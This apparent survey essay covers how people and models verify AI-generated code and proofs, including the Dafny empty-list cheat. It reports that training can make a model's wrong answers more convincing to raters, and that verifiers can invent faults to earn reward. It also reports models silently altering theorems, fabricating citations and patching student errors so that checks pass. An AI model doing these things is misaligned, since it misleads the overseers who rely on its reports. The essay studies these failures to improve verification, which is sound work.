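The result on labels seems to conflict with the surveys, in which many people said they would be stricter with AI-written code. The simplest explanation is that people overestimate their own strictness. Another is that the experiment involved one small revision to code that the participants would never have to maintain, while practitioners answering a survey are thinking of whole pull requests in projects they are responsible for. The experiment may also have missed a real effect.

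The two kinds of study may concern different moments in a review. The 43.9 percent who would block an AI-written change were asked what they do when they are still in doubt. When a wrong revision looks right, the reviewer has no doubt and so never applies this strict rule. If that is what happens, asking reviewers to be more suspicious of AI-written code in general will help less than giving them something that exposes a particular mistake, such as a failing test.

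Earlier experiments on labels had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students in which telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. In another study, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the requests were labeled as machine-written, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

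### Confidence and over-reliance

People over-rely on a tool when they accept its output more readily than its accuracy warrants. The best-known experiment on this in programming is probably *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry and colleagues (2023), in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Rahman and colleagues, participants with the assistant wrote less secure code and were also more confident that it was secure. Coding tools have changed a great deal since, so the finding about the code itself is now mostly of historical interest. The participants were also writing code with help rather than reviewing a finished change. But the mismatch between confidence and quality does not obviously depend on which model people use, since people presumably decide when to stop checking partly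 by how confident they feel.

The way developers train models could make this worse. Many models learn partly from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. Training rewards whatever the raters approve of, so it rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a right one. A reviewer's rate of false accepts therefore depends partly on the model. Someone who has learned to spot one model's mistakes may do worse with its successor, even if the successor makes fewer mistakes.

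Later survey evidence suggests that confidence is still a poor guide to how someone has checked. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in evaluating the AI's output. The ratings were not reliably associated with which checks people reported and had almost no correlation with how many (0.05). They correlated more strongly with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in one's own ability to do the task alone (0.30), but these correlations are modest. The first corresponds to only about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings.

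One explanation is that the written accounts left out many of the checks people made, which would hide a real relationship. Another is that people who trust the tool feel less need to check its output, so trust partly replaces checking. O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. They also could not tell whether any respondent's code was correct, so the survey does not replicate the finding of Perry and colleagues. It does undermine the practice of treating someone's confidence as a sign of careful checking. If a colleague says they are sure the code is fine, it makes sense to ask whether and how they checked it.

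Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. The number of checks people reported was unrelated to how long they had been programming. Experienced programmers may well learn more from the same check, because they know what a suspicious result looks like, but the survey only counted checks, so it could not show this.

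### Review load

All of this assumes that somebody looks at the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that began producing far more of it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company, which remains anonymous, gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

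The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

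The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was growing so fast. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the review and volume figures start from roughly the same level, there were 310 pull requests by April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to about 65. People at the company were therefore reviewing more than before, but they had much more code to cover, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

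Approvals without comment are hard to interpret. A reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say, which would be human verification in the sense defined earlier, or may have approved the code just to clear the queue. The records look the same either way. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for size, author and month. They also attracted about 9 percent more human comments. These findings fit with the longer looks in the eye-tracking study and suggest that reviewers took AI-written code seriously when they engaged with it.

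Despite all this, the company's crude measures of quality did not get noticeably worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. Their statistical model does not link the fall to developers' adoption of AI, however, and AI-labelled pull requests merged about as often as others. They also point out that the merge rate is a weak indicator of quality once reviewing has become more lenient or more automated.

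Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, are more informative, because developers would probably undo more code later if reviewers were letting through a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but that share can fall even when developers are undoing more changes, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. In the week or two after an AI-labelled pull request, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

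He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right, and that they cannot rule out slower damage. Less human review may have done so little visible harm because the reviews that disappeared were not catching much, or because the AI reviewers caught the same problems. Some problems may also remain undiscovered, since people revert a change only after they notice a fault. A change that stops a page from loading is likely to be reverted the same day, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The study covers one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools and may have applied its AI label to safer changes, so other companies could fare worse.

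Public projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction, toward more human review of agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly builds a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, but it begins with an analysis of pull requests on GitHub. Among merged pull requests written by AI agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near 14 percent by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones.

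That conclusion depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the agent for the code examined it; the comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. This developer could count as a reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues report that agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones under the first definition and less under the second. The developer's check is probably somewhere in between, since they can spot the agent's slips but are less likely to notice a misunderstanding in their own request.

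Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. This need not contradict Agarwal and colleagues' own figures, because a project can review a larger share of its pull requests while each review gets more perfunctory. To detect that, a company would have to track the depth of reviews as well as their number, as He and colleagues recommend. They also recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. The company they studied had measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose whether or not anyone had read the code.

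## Checking reasoning in natural language

A prose proof cannot be run like code, so a reader has to check it by working out whether each sentence follows from what came before. The same is true of most other reasoning that people ask models for, such as legal arguments, but the best evidence on this kind of checking comes from mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether an argument is right.

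### What a competent reader does

The product of two consecutive even numbers is always divisible by 8. A short proof is that one of the numbers is divisible by 4 and the other by 2, so their product is divisible by 8. This is correct, but it leaves out why one of the numbers must be divisible by 4. A competent reader fills the gap, perhaps without noticing, by recalling that every second even number is a multiple of 4. The reader may also try a case, such as 6 × 8 = 48, and look for where the proof uses each assumption. The claim is false without the word "consecutive", since 2 × 6 = 12, so any correct proof must rely on that assumption, as this one does in the step it leaves out.

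Readers also look for counterexamples to single steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's attempt at a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The attempt first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. Later it treats this as meaning that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The two statements sound alike, and a reader at normal speed could easily miss the error. But the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and violates the second, and a reader looking for a counterexample will find one in seconds.

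Readers have to judge how big a gap in an argument they should be willing to fill. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a disagreement over such a gap in a proof by Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. In a proof about Erdős problem 1051, Aletheia justified an important deduction by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four of the five mathematicians who graded the proof thought this was standard enough to accept, but the fifth marked the proof incorrect because the step was not rigorous enough. They debated it and still disagreed, so the published paper uses a proof from another run of the model.

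The mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, and one could reject the step without thinking it was false. An explicit criterion might have settled the dispute, such as requiring that a graduate student in the field be able to fill each gap from a textbook. Without one, it is unclear whether the fifth mathematician wrongly rejected the proof or the other four wrongly accepted it.

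### Trust from a community of readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof mainly because others read it, explain it to colleagues, teach it, simplify it and use it to prove other things. Mistakes tend to come to light along the way. They argued that hardly anyone will read or build on a proof that a program is correct, because it is long, full of trivial detail and about a single program. They concluded that such proofs could not earn trust in the way that mathematical proofs do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites their paper.

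They seem right about how mathematicians come to trust proofs. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later posted corrections. According to one revision note, N. Tedesco had pointed out a mistake in the calculations for a lemma. In another, the authors admit that a lemma's proof is wrong and that they no longer know whether their main result is true. But finding errors this way can be slow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood did not find the flaw until eleven years later.

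The usual reply to the second half of the argument is that a program can check, step by step, proofs that are too long and tedious for people to read. The four-colour theorem later became a good example. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that relied on computer calculations too long to check by hand, which made many mathematicians uneasy. In 2008, Georges Gonthier described a fully formal proof in which a proof assistant had checked every step. The community then has to trust the checker, but it is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and the same checker can be used for all of them.

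This reply seems right about correctness, but people still have to judge whether a theorem matters and whether it is the one they meant, as with the unit-distance proof and problem 124.

In 1979, programs could check only formal proofs, because none could follow prose. Language models can now try to check prose proofs too, and the need is large because, as Feng and colleagues point out, models produce candidate solutions easily while few experts can judge them. A model can reread a tedious proof as many times as needed. But a hundred copies of one model can't replace a community of readers, because they share their training and probably many of their blind spots. Whether to trust a model verifier therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

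### Training a model to find faults

Developers used to train models to do mathematics mostly by rewarding correct final answers. This method can reward bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and it doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train a model that writes them.

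They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and predicts the score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

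$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

multiplied by a format term that is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

This scheme is flawed because the reward depends only on the score. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that misses this error but wrongly reports a missing case will also predict 0 and earn the full reward. Training would then encourage the verifier to recognize bad proofs, perhaps by their style, without identifying their errors. An author who used the verifier's report to repair the proof would be fixing the wrong thing.

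Shao and colleagues' remedy is "meta-verification", in which a second model reads the verifier's report and judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on reports that mathematicians had graded, then changed the verifier's reward to

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's grade for the report. Since the terms multiply, a verifier that predicts the right score but invents the fault now earns little or nothing, provided that the second model notices.

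The average quality of the reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier assigned the quality grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from the meta-verifier. The reports may well have improved, but the evidence would be more convincing if mathematicians had graded a sample of old and new reports without knowing which was which.

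Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one go tends to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws. To discourage this, they reward the proof-writing model partly for assessing itself honestly. With the format term left out, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate the self-assessment is. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof that the model correctly calls perfect earns 1. Owning up is therefore better than bluffing, and solving the problem is much better than either. But both terms depend on the verifier, so a wrong proof that fools it earns as much as a right one. This is the same hazard that Wen and colleagues found with human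 raters.

For the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then picks the 64 proofs with the best average scores, rewrites them in response to some of the objections, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. If a proof passes all 64 checks, the system stops and accepts it. Mathematicians who graded the best proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

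Shao and colleagues report that for every problem their system fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks. A user instead needs to know how often a proof that passes all 64 is wrong, and the two dozen contest problems are too few to estimate this well. The same model also writes and checks the proofs, so repeating the checks won't catch a mistake that it consistently overlooks.

### Keeping the prover and the verifier apart

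In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source system for research problems, which they designed in response to mistakes they saw coding agents make. In their earliest attempts, one model wrote the proofs and checked them in separate calls, and it often missed its own subtle errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the same weakness in other agents that work purely in prose, especially when they evaluate their own long proofs.

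QED's verifier therefore receives only the problem and the finished proof, without the working that led to it. The system can also use different models for proving and verifying, but each successful run used models from a single company, and most used one model for everything. The prover and verifier were therefore separated mainly by the information each received.

An and colleagues also found that models changed the problem. A model might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the whole theorem. A proof that something holds for infinitely many numbers, for example, can look like a proof that it holds for all of them. The argument may be valid, so someone who checks only the steps may find nothing wrong.

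Models also invented theorems, or cited real sources that didn't contain the claimed result. An and colleagues say that, without a dedicated check, a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs had errors like these. Models also tended to explain easy steps at length while justifying hard ones with words like "clearly".

QED looks for these problems in two stages. The structural stage compares the theorem that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. It also opens each cited source to see whether the exact statement is there and whether the proof meets its conditions, and it checks that the smaller claims add up to the main one. The detailed stage goes through the argument step by step, but only if the proof passes all the structural checks. An and colleagues split the work because a single agent checking everything tended to miss critical problems. They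 also make the prover mark its hardest original steps, and vague language inside a marked step counts against the proof.

They tested some of these rules by removing them for two problems in probability. Without the citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Without the marking rule, the prover worked out the easier half of the result and left the harder half as a sketch. Two problems are too few to measure how much each rule helps, but they show that the rules address mistakes models actually make.

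### What experts found among the accepted answers

Mathematicians gave QED 18 research projects with no known solution, and it solved five without human guidance. The main version of the verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts who had contributed the projects later accepted all 17, which An and colleagues report as an "observed false positive rate" of 0 out of 17.

The false positive rate reported here is the share of accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong. The term normally means the share of wrong proofs that a verifier accepts, but the reported figure is arguably more useful to someone holding an accepted proof. It is based on only 17 accepted proofs, all of them correct. If 16 percent of the proofs this verifier accepts were wrong, 17 correct ones in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent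 level, with a true share of up to about 16 percent.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes the 17 cases are independent. QED solved only five projects, so several of the 17 proofs must belong to the same project and may share ideas. If the proofs count as only five independent cases, the bound rises to about 45 percent.

The figure also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. An and colleagues don't report how many of the other 197 candidates were correct, and a verifier that rejected nine correct proofs for every one it accepted could have the same perfect record. They had good reason not to check, since experts would have had to read 197 more research-level proofs. But for an open problem, a correct proof that the verifier rejected could be the most valuable thing the system produced.

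Feng and colleagues got much less encouraging results from Aletheia. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia's verifier as identifying flaws in candidate solutions in natural language. In December 2025, the team ran the agent on the 700 Erdős problems still marked as open on the website that collects them, and 212 answers came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found that 137, or 68.5 percent, were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

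The remaining 50 correct answers were valid solutions to unintended versions of the problems, and many of these versions were trivial. Some problems were misstated on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. These answers passed verification but failed validation, as the solution to problem 124 apparently did.

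The team found already-published solutions to nine of the 13 problems with meaningful answers, which leaves four answers that appear to be new. At one stage they had counted nine as new. Searching the literature and working out what the problems meant took the team longer than checking the mathematics.

Differences in how the verifiers were used help explain why QED's had no known failures in 17 cases while Aletheia's had 137 in 200. The QED runs used newer models and a stricter procedure, and experts had posed the problems themselves, so there was less doubt about what the problems meant. Aletheia's verifier had to cut 700 answers down to a number that a small team could read. If the other 488 answers were all wrong, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or about 22 percent, which is the lowest rate of false accepts that fits the counts. Even at that rate, most of the answers it passed were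 wrong, because so few of the original answers were right.

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used two fairly small models to write mathematics exam questions for the final year of school in Vietnam, with answers and worked solutions. The same model that writes a draft then checks it under different instructions. A draft must pass three checks in a row, and the model can revise it up to three times. With each model, the process produced an accepted draft for 47 of the 50 questions requested.

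Mathematics educators then reviewed 44 questions from one model and 39 from the other without knowing which model had written them. About 56 percent of each model's questions met the full standard, which requires a question to have the right level of difficulty and be clear enough for an examination, as well as being mathematically correct. The educators rated about 95 percent of the questions mathematically correct, so the gap between 56 percent and the 94 percent acceptance rate does not mean that the verifier is wrong almost half the time. They flagged wrong answers only twice, and their most common complaint, accounting for 14 of the 32 flags, was an invalid problem statement.

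The human reviewers seem to have missed errors too. One question that Nguyen and colleagues print asks for the plane containing a given point and a given line. The official answer is option A, 5x − 2y − 3z = 0, but option C, −5x + 2y + 3z = 0, is the same equation with the signs reversed and describes the same plane, so the question has two right answers. Two reviewers rated it mathematically correct and failed it because it was unclear.

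| | QED | Aletheia | VeriMath, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the model verifier | 17 of 214 proofs | 212 of 700 answers | 47 of 50 requests, for each model |
| Judged by people | 17 | 200 | 44 and 39 |
| Mathematically wrong | 0 | 68.5% | 4.5% and 6.4% |
| Failed the fuller standard | Not reported separately | 93.5% | 43.2% and 43.6% |
| Fuller standard | – | Also answers the intended question | Also fits the syllabus and level, and is clear |

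Ranking the verifiers by these figures would be a mistake. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly warns that reported AI results on the Erdős problems are "not exchangeable trials", partly because screening by a model and review by an expert support different claims.

### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that repeating a model's unreliable check and taking a majority vote hardly helps. A subtle mistake may be caught in only three readings out of twelve, so the majority vote would miss it. "Pessimistic verification" instead rejects a proof if any single reading finds an error. DeepSeekMath-V2's rule that a proof must pass all 64 checks is a compute-intensive version of the same idea.

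Huang and colleagues compare three ways of having a model check a proof. The simplest is to check the whole proof several times. The second is to split the proof into chunks of a few lines and have the model concentrate on one chunk at a time. In the third, "progressive" verification, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and an obviously bad proof may need only one.

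A test of the progressive version used GPT-5-mini, an older and cheaper model, on 300 olympiad-level solutions that people had graded. Judging by the reported scores, a single ordinary check missed about 32 percent of the flawed solutions, and the progressive version missed about 16 percent. But the progressive version also rejected more of the good solutions, 14.3 percent compared with 7.7 percent.

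Some of these refusals may have been right. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the refused solutions that the human graders had called correct. Of the 20 sampled solutions that GPT-5-mini had objected to, 10 contained a critical error that the graders had missed, and only four of the objections were nonsense. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 out of 10 objections pointed to critical errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 out of 20 were nonsense. Pessimism therefore only makes sense with a model whose objections are usually sound, because otherwise repeated checks mostly give it more chances to refuse a good proof.

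Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks underrate strong verifiers. This is plausible, but they apparently knew the model's objections when they read each solution, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model.

In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro revised its own solutions to the 2025 olympiad problems until the verifier accepted them. It scored 13 points out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with twelve parallel checks of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks. Progressive checking used about a quarter less computation than the twelve parallel checks, but nearly eight times as much as the unaided model. On problem 5, however, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking. With only six problems, chance could explain part of these differences.

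### Breaking a proof into modules

Splitting a proof every few lines can separate a step from the facts it relies on. Barkallah and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the proof as a series of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary language. They call this "Pseudo-Formalization" because it borrows the structure of a formal proof without the formal language. The rewritten proof also records which assumptions carry over from one module to the next and which modules rely on which others, and this reliance cannot be circular.

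The model then checks each module separately. It assumes the conclusions of the modules that this one relies on, and checks whether the argument proves its claim. A further step collects the reported problems and selects those that matter for that kind of document, since a typo might be acceptable in a draft but not in a published paper. In the olympiad example, the rewriting puts the statement that S cannot contain both a number and its negative next to the lemma that misuses it, so the verifier can compare the two without reading the rest of the proof.

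Barkallah and colleagues prove that if a proof is rewritten as modules that are short, rely on only a few others and aren't deeply nested, each check needs a limited amount of text, however long the whole proof is. This should help because models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. The theorem doesn't show that the individual checks are right, and it assumes that somebody has already rewritten the proof well.

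One study compared the modular method with asking the same model to check the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems, both methods found about 90 percent of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method raised 28 percent fewer false alarms per proof. Research papers were much harder to check. In 100 corrected papers with 109 acknowledged errors, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the errors after eight runs, although the modular method found more. Both also flagged several problems per paper that matched no acknowledged error. Some may be real mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, so the true rate of false alarms is unknown.

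The third test used AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and referee the results. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66 percent of the errors the referees had identified, compared with 54 percent for the direct method. For both methods, about three quarters of the complaints matched a referee's. More runs raised the share of errors found by the modular method to 71 percent but barely changed the share found by the direct method.

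This is the most realistic of the three tests, but it has only 16 proofs with 24 errors in total, so the gap between 54 and 66 percent is about three errors. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which excludes borderline cases like Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, where a second opinion might be most useful. They used another model to judge whether each complaint matched a referee's. They also treated the referees' list of errors as complete, which is doubtful if the graders of olympiad solutions missed as much as Huang and colleagues report.

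A model that rewrites a proof before checking it may silently fill a gap and approve an argument the author never made, or it may introduce a mistake and reject a good proof. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model compare the two versions and patch any differences, though the same model may overlook the same difference twice. They suggest training models to write their proofs in modules from the start, which would make the rewriting unnecessary. It would also help a human who has time to read only part of a proof, since each module states everything needed to judge it.

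## Formal verification and what it leaves for a person to check

A prose proof split into modules still needs a reader, human or model, to judge whether each module is sound. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program decides this by following fixed rules. But somebody must write the claim and its proof in Lean's language, and somebody must check that the formal claim matches the intended one.

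### A three-line theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) :
    a ≤ c :=
  Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first two lines give the statement that, for any natural numbers a, b and c, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. The names h₁ and h₂ refer to the two assumptions, in that order. The third line is the proof. It uses `Nat.le_trans`, a fact from Lean's library that joins two inequalities when the first ends where the second begins. The kernel checks that the two assumptions fit this fact, derives a ≤ c, and confirms that this matches the statement. If h₂ came before h₁ in the proof, the first inequality would end in c and the second would begin with a, so Lean would reject it.

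Most proofs are much longer, and people usually write them as a series of commands called tactics. A tactic might split a claim into cases or replace it with something simpler, and the proof is finished when nothing is left to prove. Lean then assembles a complete proof for the kernel to check. A badly chosen tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the proof.

### What has to be trusted

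Even a small kernel could have a bug, but independent programs can recheck its work.

A proof also depends on its axioms, the claims that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but users can add others, and a false axiom may let them prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. This list is worth reading before relying on a result, because it also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

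In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe Theo, a system that translates research papers into Lean. By design, Theo normally declares a paper's cited theorems as axioms instead of proving them again. They compare this to peer review, in which referees don't usually recheck every cited result. Of the seven papers they formalised, two needed no extra axioms. For the other five, the proof can be trusted only if the cited results are correct and were translated accurately into Lean. Once a proof is finished, a tool restores the original statement and recompiles the file, in case the model changed the theorem to make it easier to prove.

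A proof about a program also depends on a model of the machine. In ordinary arithmetic, x + 1 is always greater than x, but on many machines adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer gives a negative number. A proof that treats the program's numbers as ordinary integers can therefore be valid while the program fails.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes code together with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Dafny turns both into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Programmers often don't have to write a proof, though loops usually need hints. Unlike Lean, Dafny has no small kernel that rechecks the result, so users have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which are much larger programs. If the solver fails, either the code is wrong or the proof was too hard to find.

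### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of whole numbers but specifies only that the output is in order. Dafny accepts this program:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires each number in the output `b` to be no larger than any number after it. The code between the braces ignores the input and always returns an empty list. Dafny correctly accepts this code, because an empty list has no numbers that could be out of order.

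The specification fails to connect the output to the input. Some obvious repairs leave room for other cheats, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

| Specification | An output it allows for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, with the same values, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | Only [1, 3, 3] |

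The last version takes one more line of Dafny:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. The multiset of [3, 1, 3] contains one 1 and two 3s, and the multiset of the empty list contains nothing. Dafny now has to prove that the input and output have equal multisets for every possible input. With the cheat, they are equal only when the input is empty, so Dafny rejects it. With both conditions in place, each list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output.

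Dafny's first verdict gave no sign that a condition was missing. Even the repaired specification might not be what the user needs. If the program sorts customer records by surname, the specification allows two customers called Smith to come out in either order. It also doesn't limit how long the sorting takes.

Assuming too much is just as dangerous. If the programmer adds an assumption that the input has fewer than zero elements, Dafny accepts the empty-list code again, even with both conditions. No input satisfies the assumption, so the code never has to do anything, and logicians call such a result vacuous.

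### Whether the statement is easier to check

With formal verification, a person therefore checks the statement instead of the proof. This is probably easier for the three-line theorem and for most claims about familiar objects.

Whether a formal statement matches the prose is less clear in research mathematics, where a short statement may depend on pages of definitions. Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and Lean's library sets 1/0 equal to 0. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues point out that no program can settle whether the two match, because the prose has no formal meaning to compare the formal statement with.

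Theo partly addresses this by testing each new definition before using it. It writes down several well-known facts about the concept and tries to prove them. For example, if a prime is defined as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, without excluding 1, the proof that every prime is greater than 1 will fail. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these facts to unit tests. They have the same weakness, since a wrong definition can satisfy every fact chosen for the test.

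### Students who could not read Lean

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can check a translation into a formal language without knowing that language. LeanSide lets students write a proof in ordinary mathematics. It turns each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove it, and then translates the statement back into ordinary mathematics without using the student's text. The student compares the result with the original step. This method, called back-translation, tests faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one.

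The 23 participants, most of them undergraduates on a linear algebra course, submitted 137 proofs, and experts judged 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected about 27 percent. Guo and colleagues had chosen fast models and supported them with a library of facts from the expected solutions, so a correct proof that took an unusual route could be rejected. LeanSide rejected only 4 percent of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, but the average proof had more than eight steps, and one rejected step was enough for the whole proof to be rejected. Stronger provers should reduce these errors.

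Mistranslation is a more serious problem. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent) but 22 of 117 wrong ones (about 19 percent). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices no longer had matching dimensions. Lean can't compile a statement like that, so the model kept rewriting it until it compiled, and corrected the slip in the process. LeanSide could then mark the student's wrong step green for "verified".

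Students caught many of these errors. They agreed with the experts on 83 percent of the unfaithful steps and 87 percent of the faithful ones, and in 11 revisions a silent repair helped them discover their own mistake. However, a researcher sat with each student and asked after every round whether the translations matched what the student meant. Students would probably do worse alone, since Guo and colleagues saw them concentrate on the steps with error messages and sometimes miss unfaithful steps marked green. LeanSide makes users confirm every translation before they submit, but by then they may have spent several rounds building on a wrong one.

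Showing students the Lean code helped much less. After a five-minute introduction to the language, 20 of the 23 said reading the code gave them nothing they needed. The other three learned something from its comments. One of them found that a step was true only because both sides equaled zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

### When a formal proof counts as evidence

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, have a model compare the statements instead. Their system, FaithSieve, looks for the first wrong step in a prose proof and sets two conditions for using a result from Lean as evidence. The result must be local, meaning that it concerns the very step in question. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't vindicate either step, because the prover may have found another route. The result must also be faithful, and the model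 scores this as

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}}\cdot S_{\text{conc}}}\cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

where $S_{\text{prem}}$ measures how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions, $S_{\text{conc}}$ does the same for the conclusion, and $S_{\text{hol}}$ is an overall grade that covers matters such as the direction of an implication. All three run from 0 to 1. A statement with perfect assumptions, a conclusion graded 0.25 and an overall grade of 0.8 scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Some faults, such as proving the converse, disqualify a statement however well it scores on everything else.

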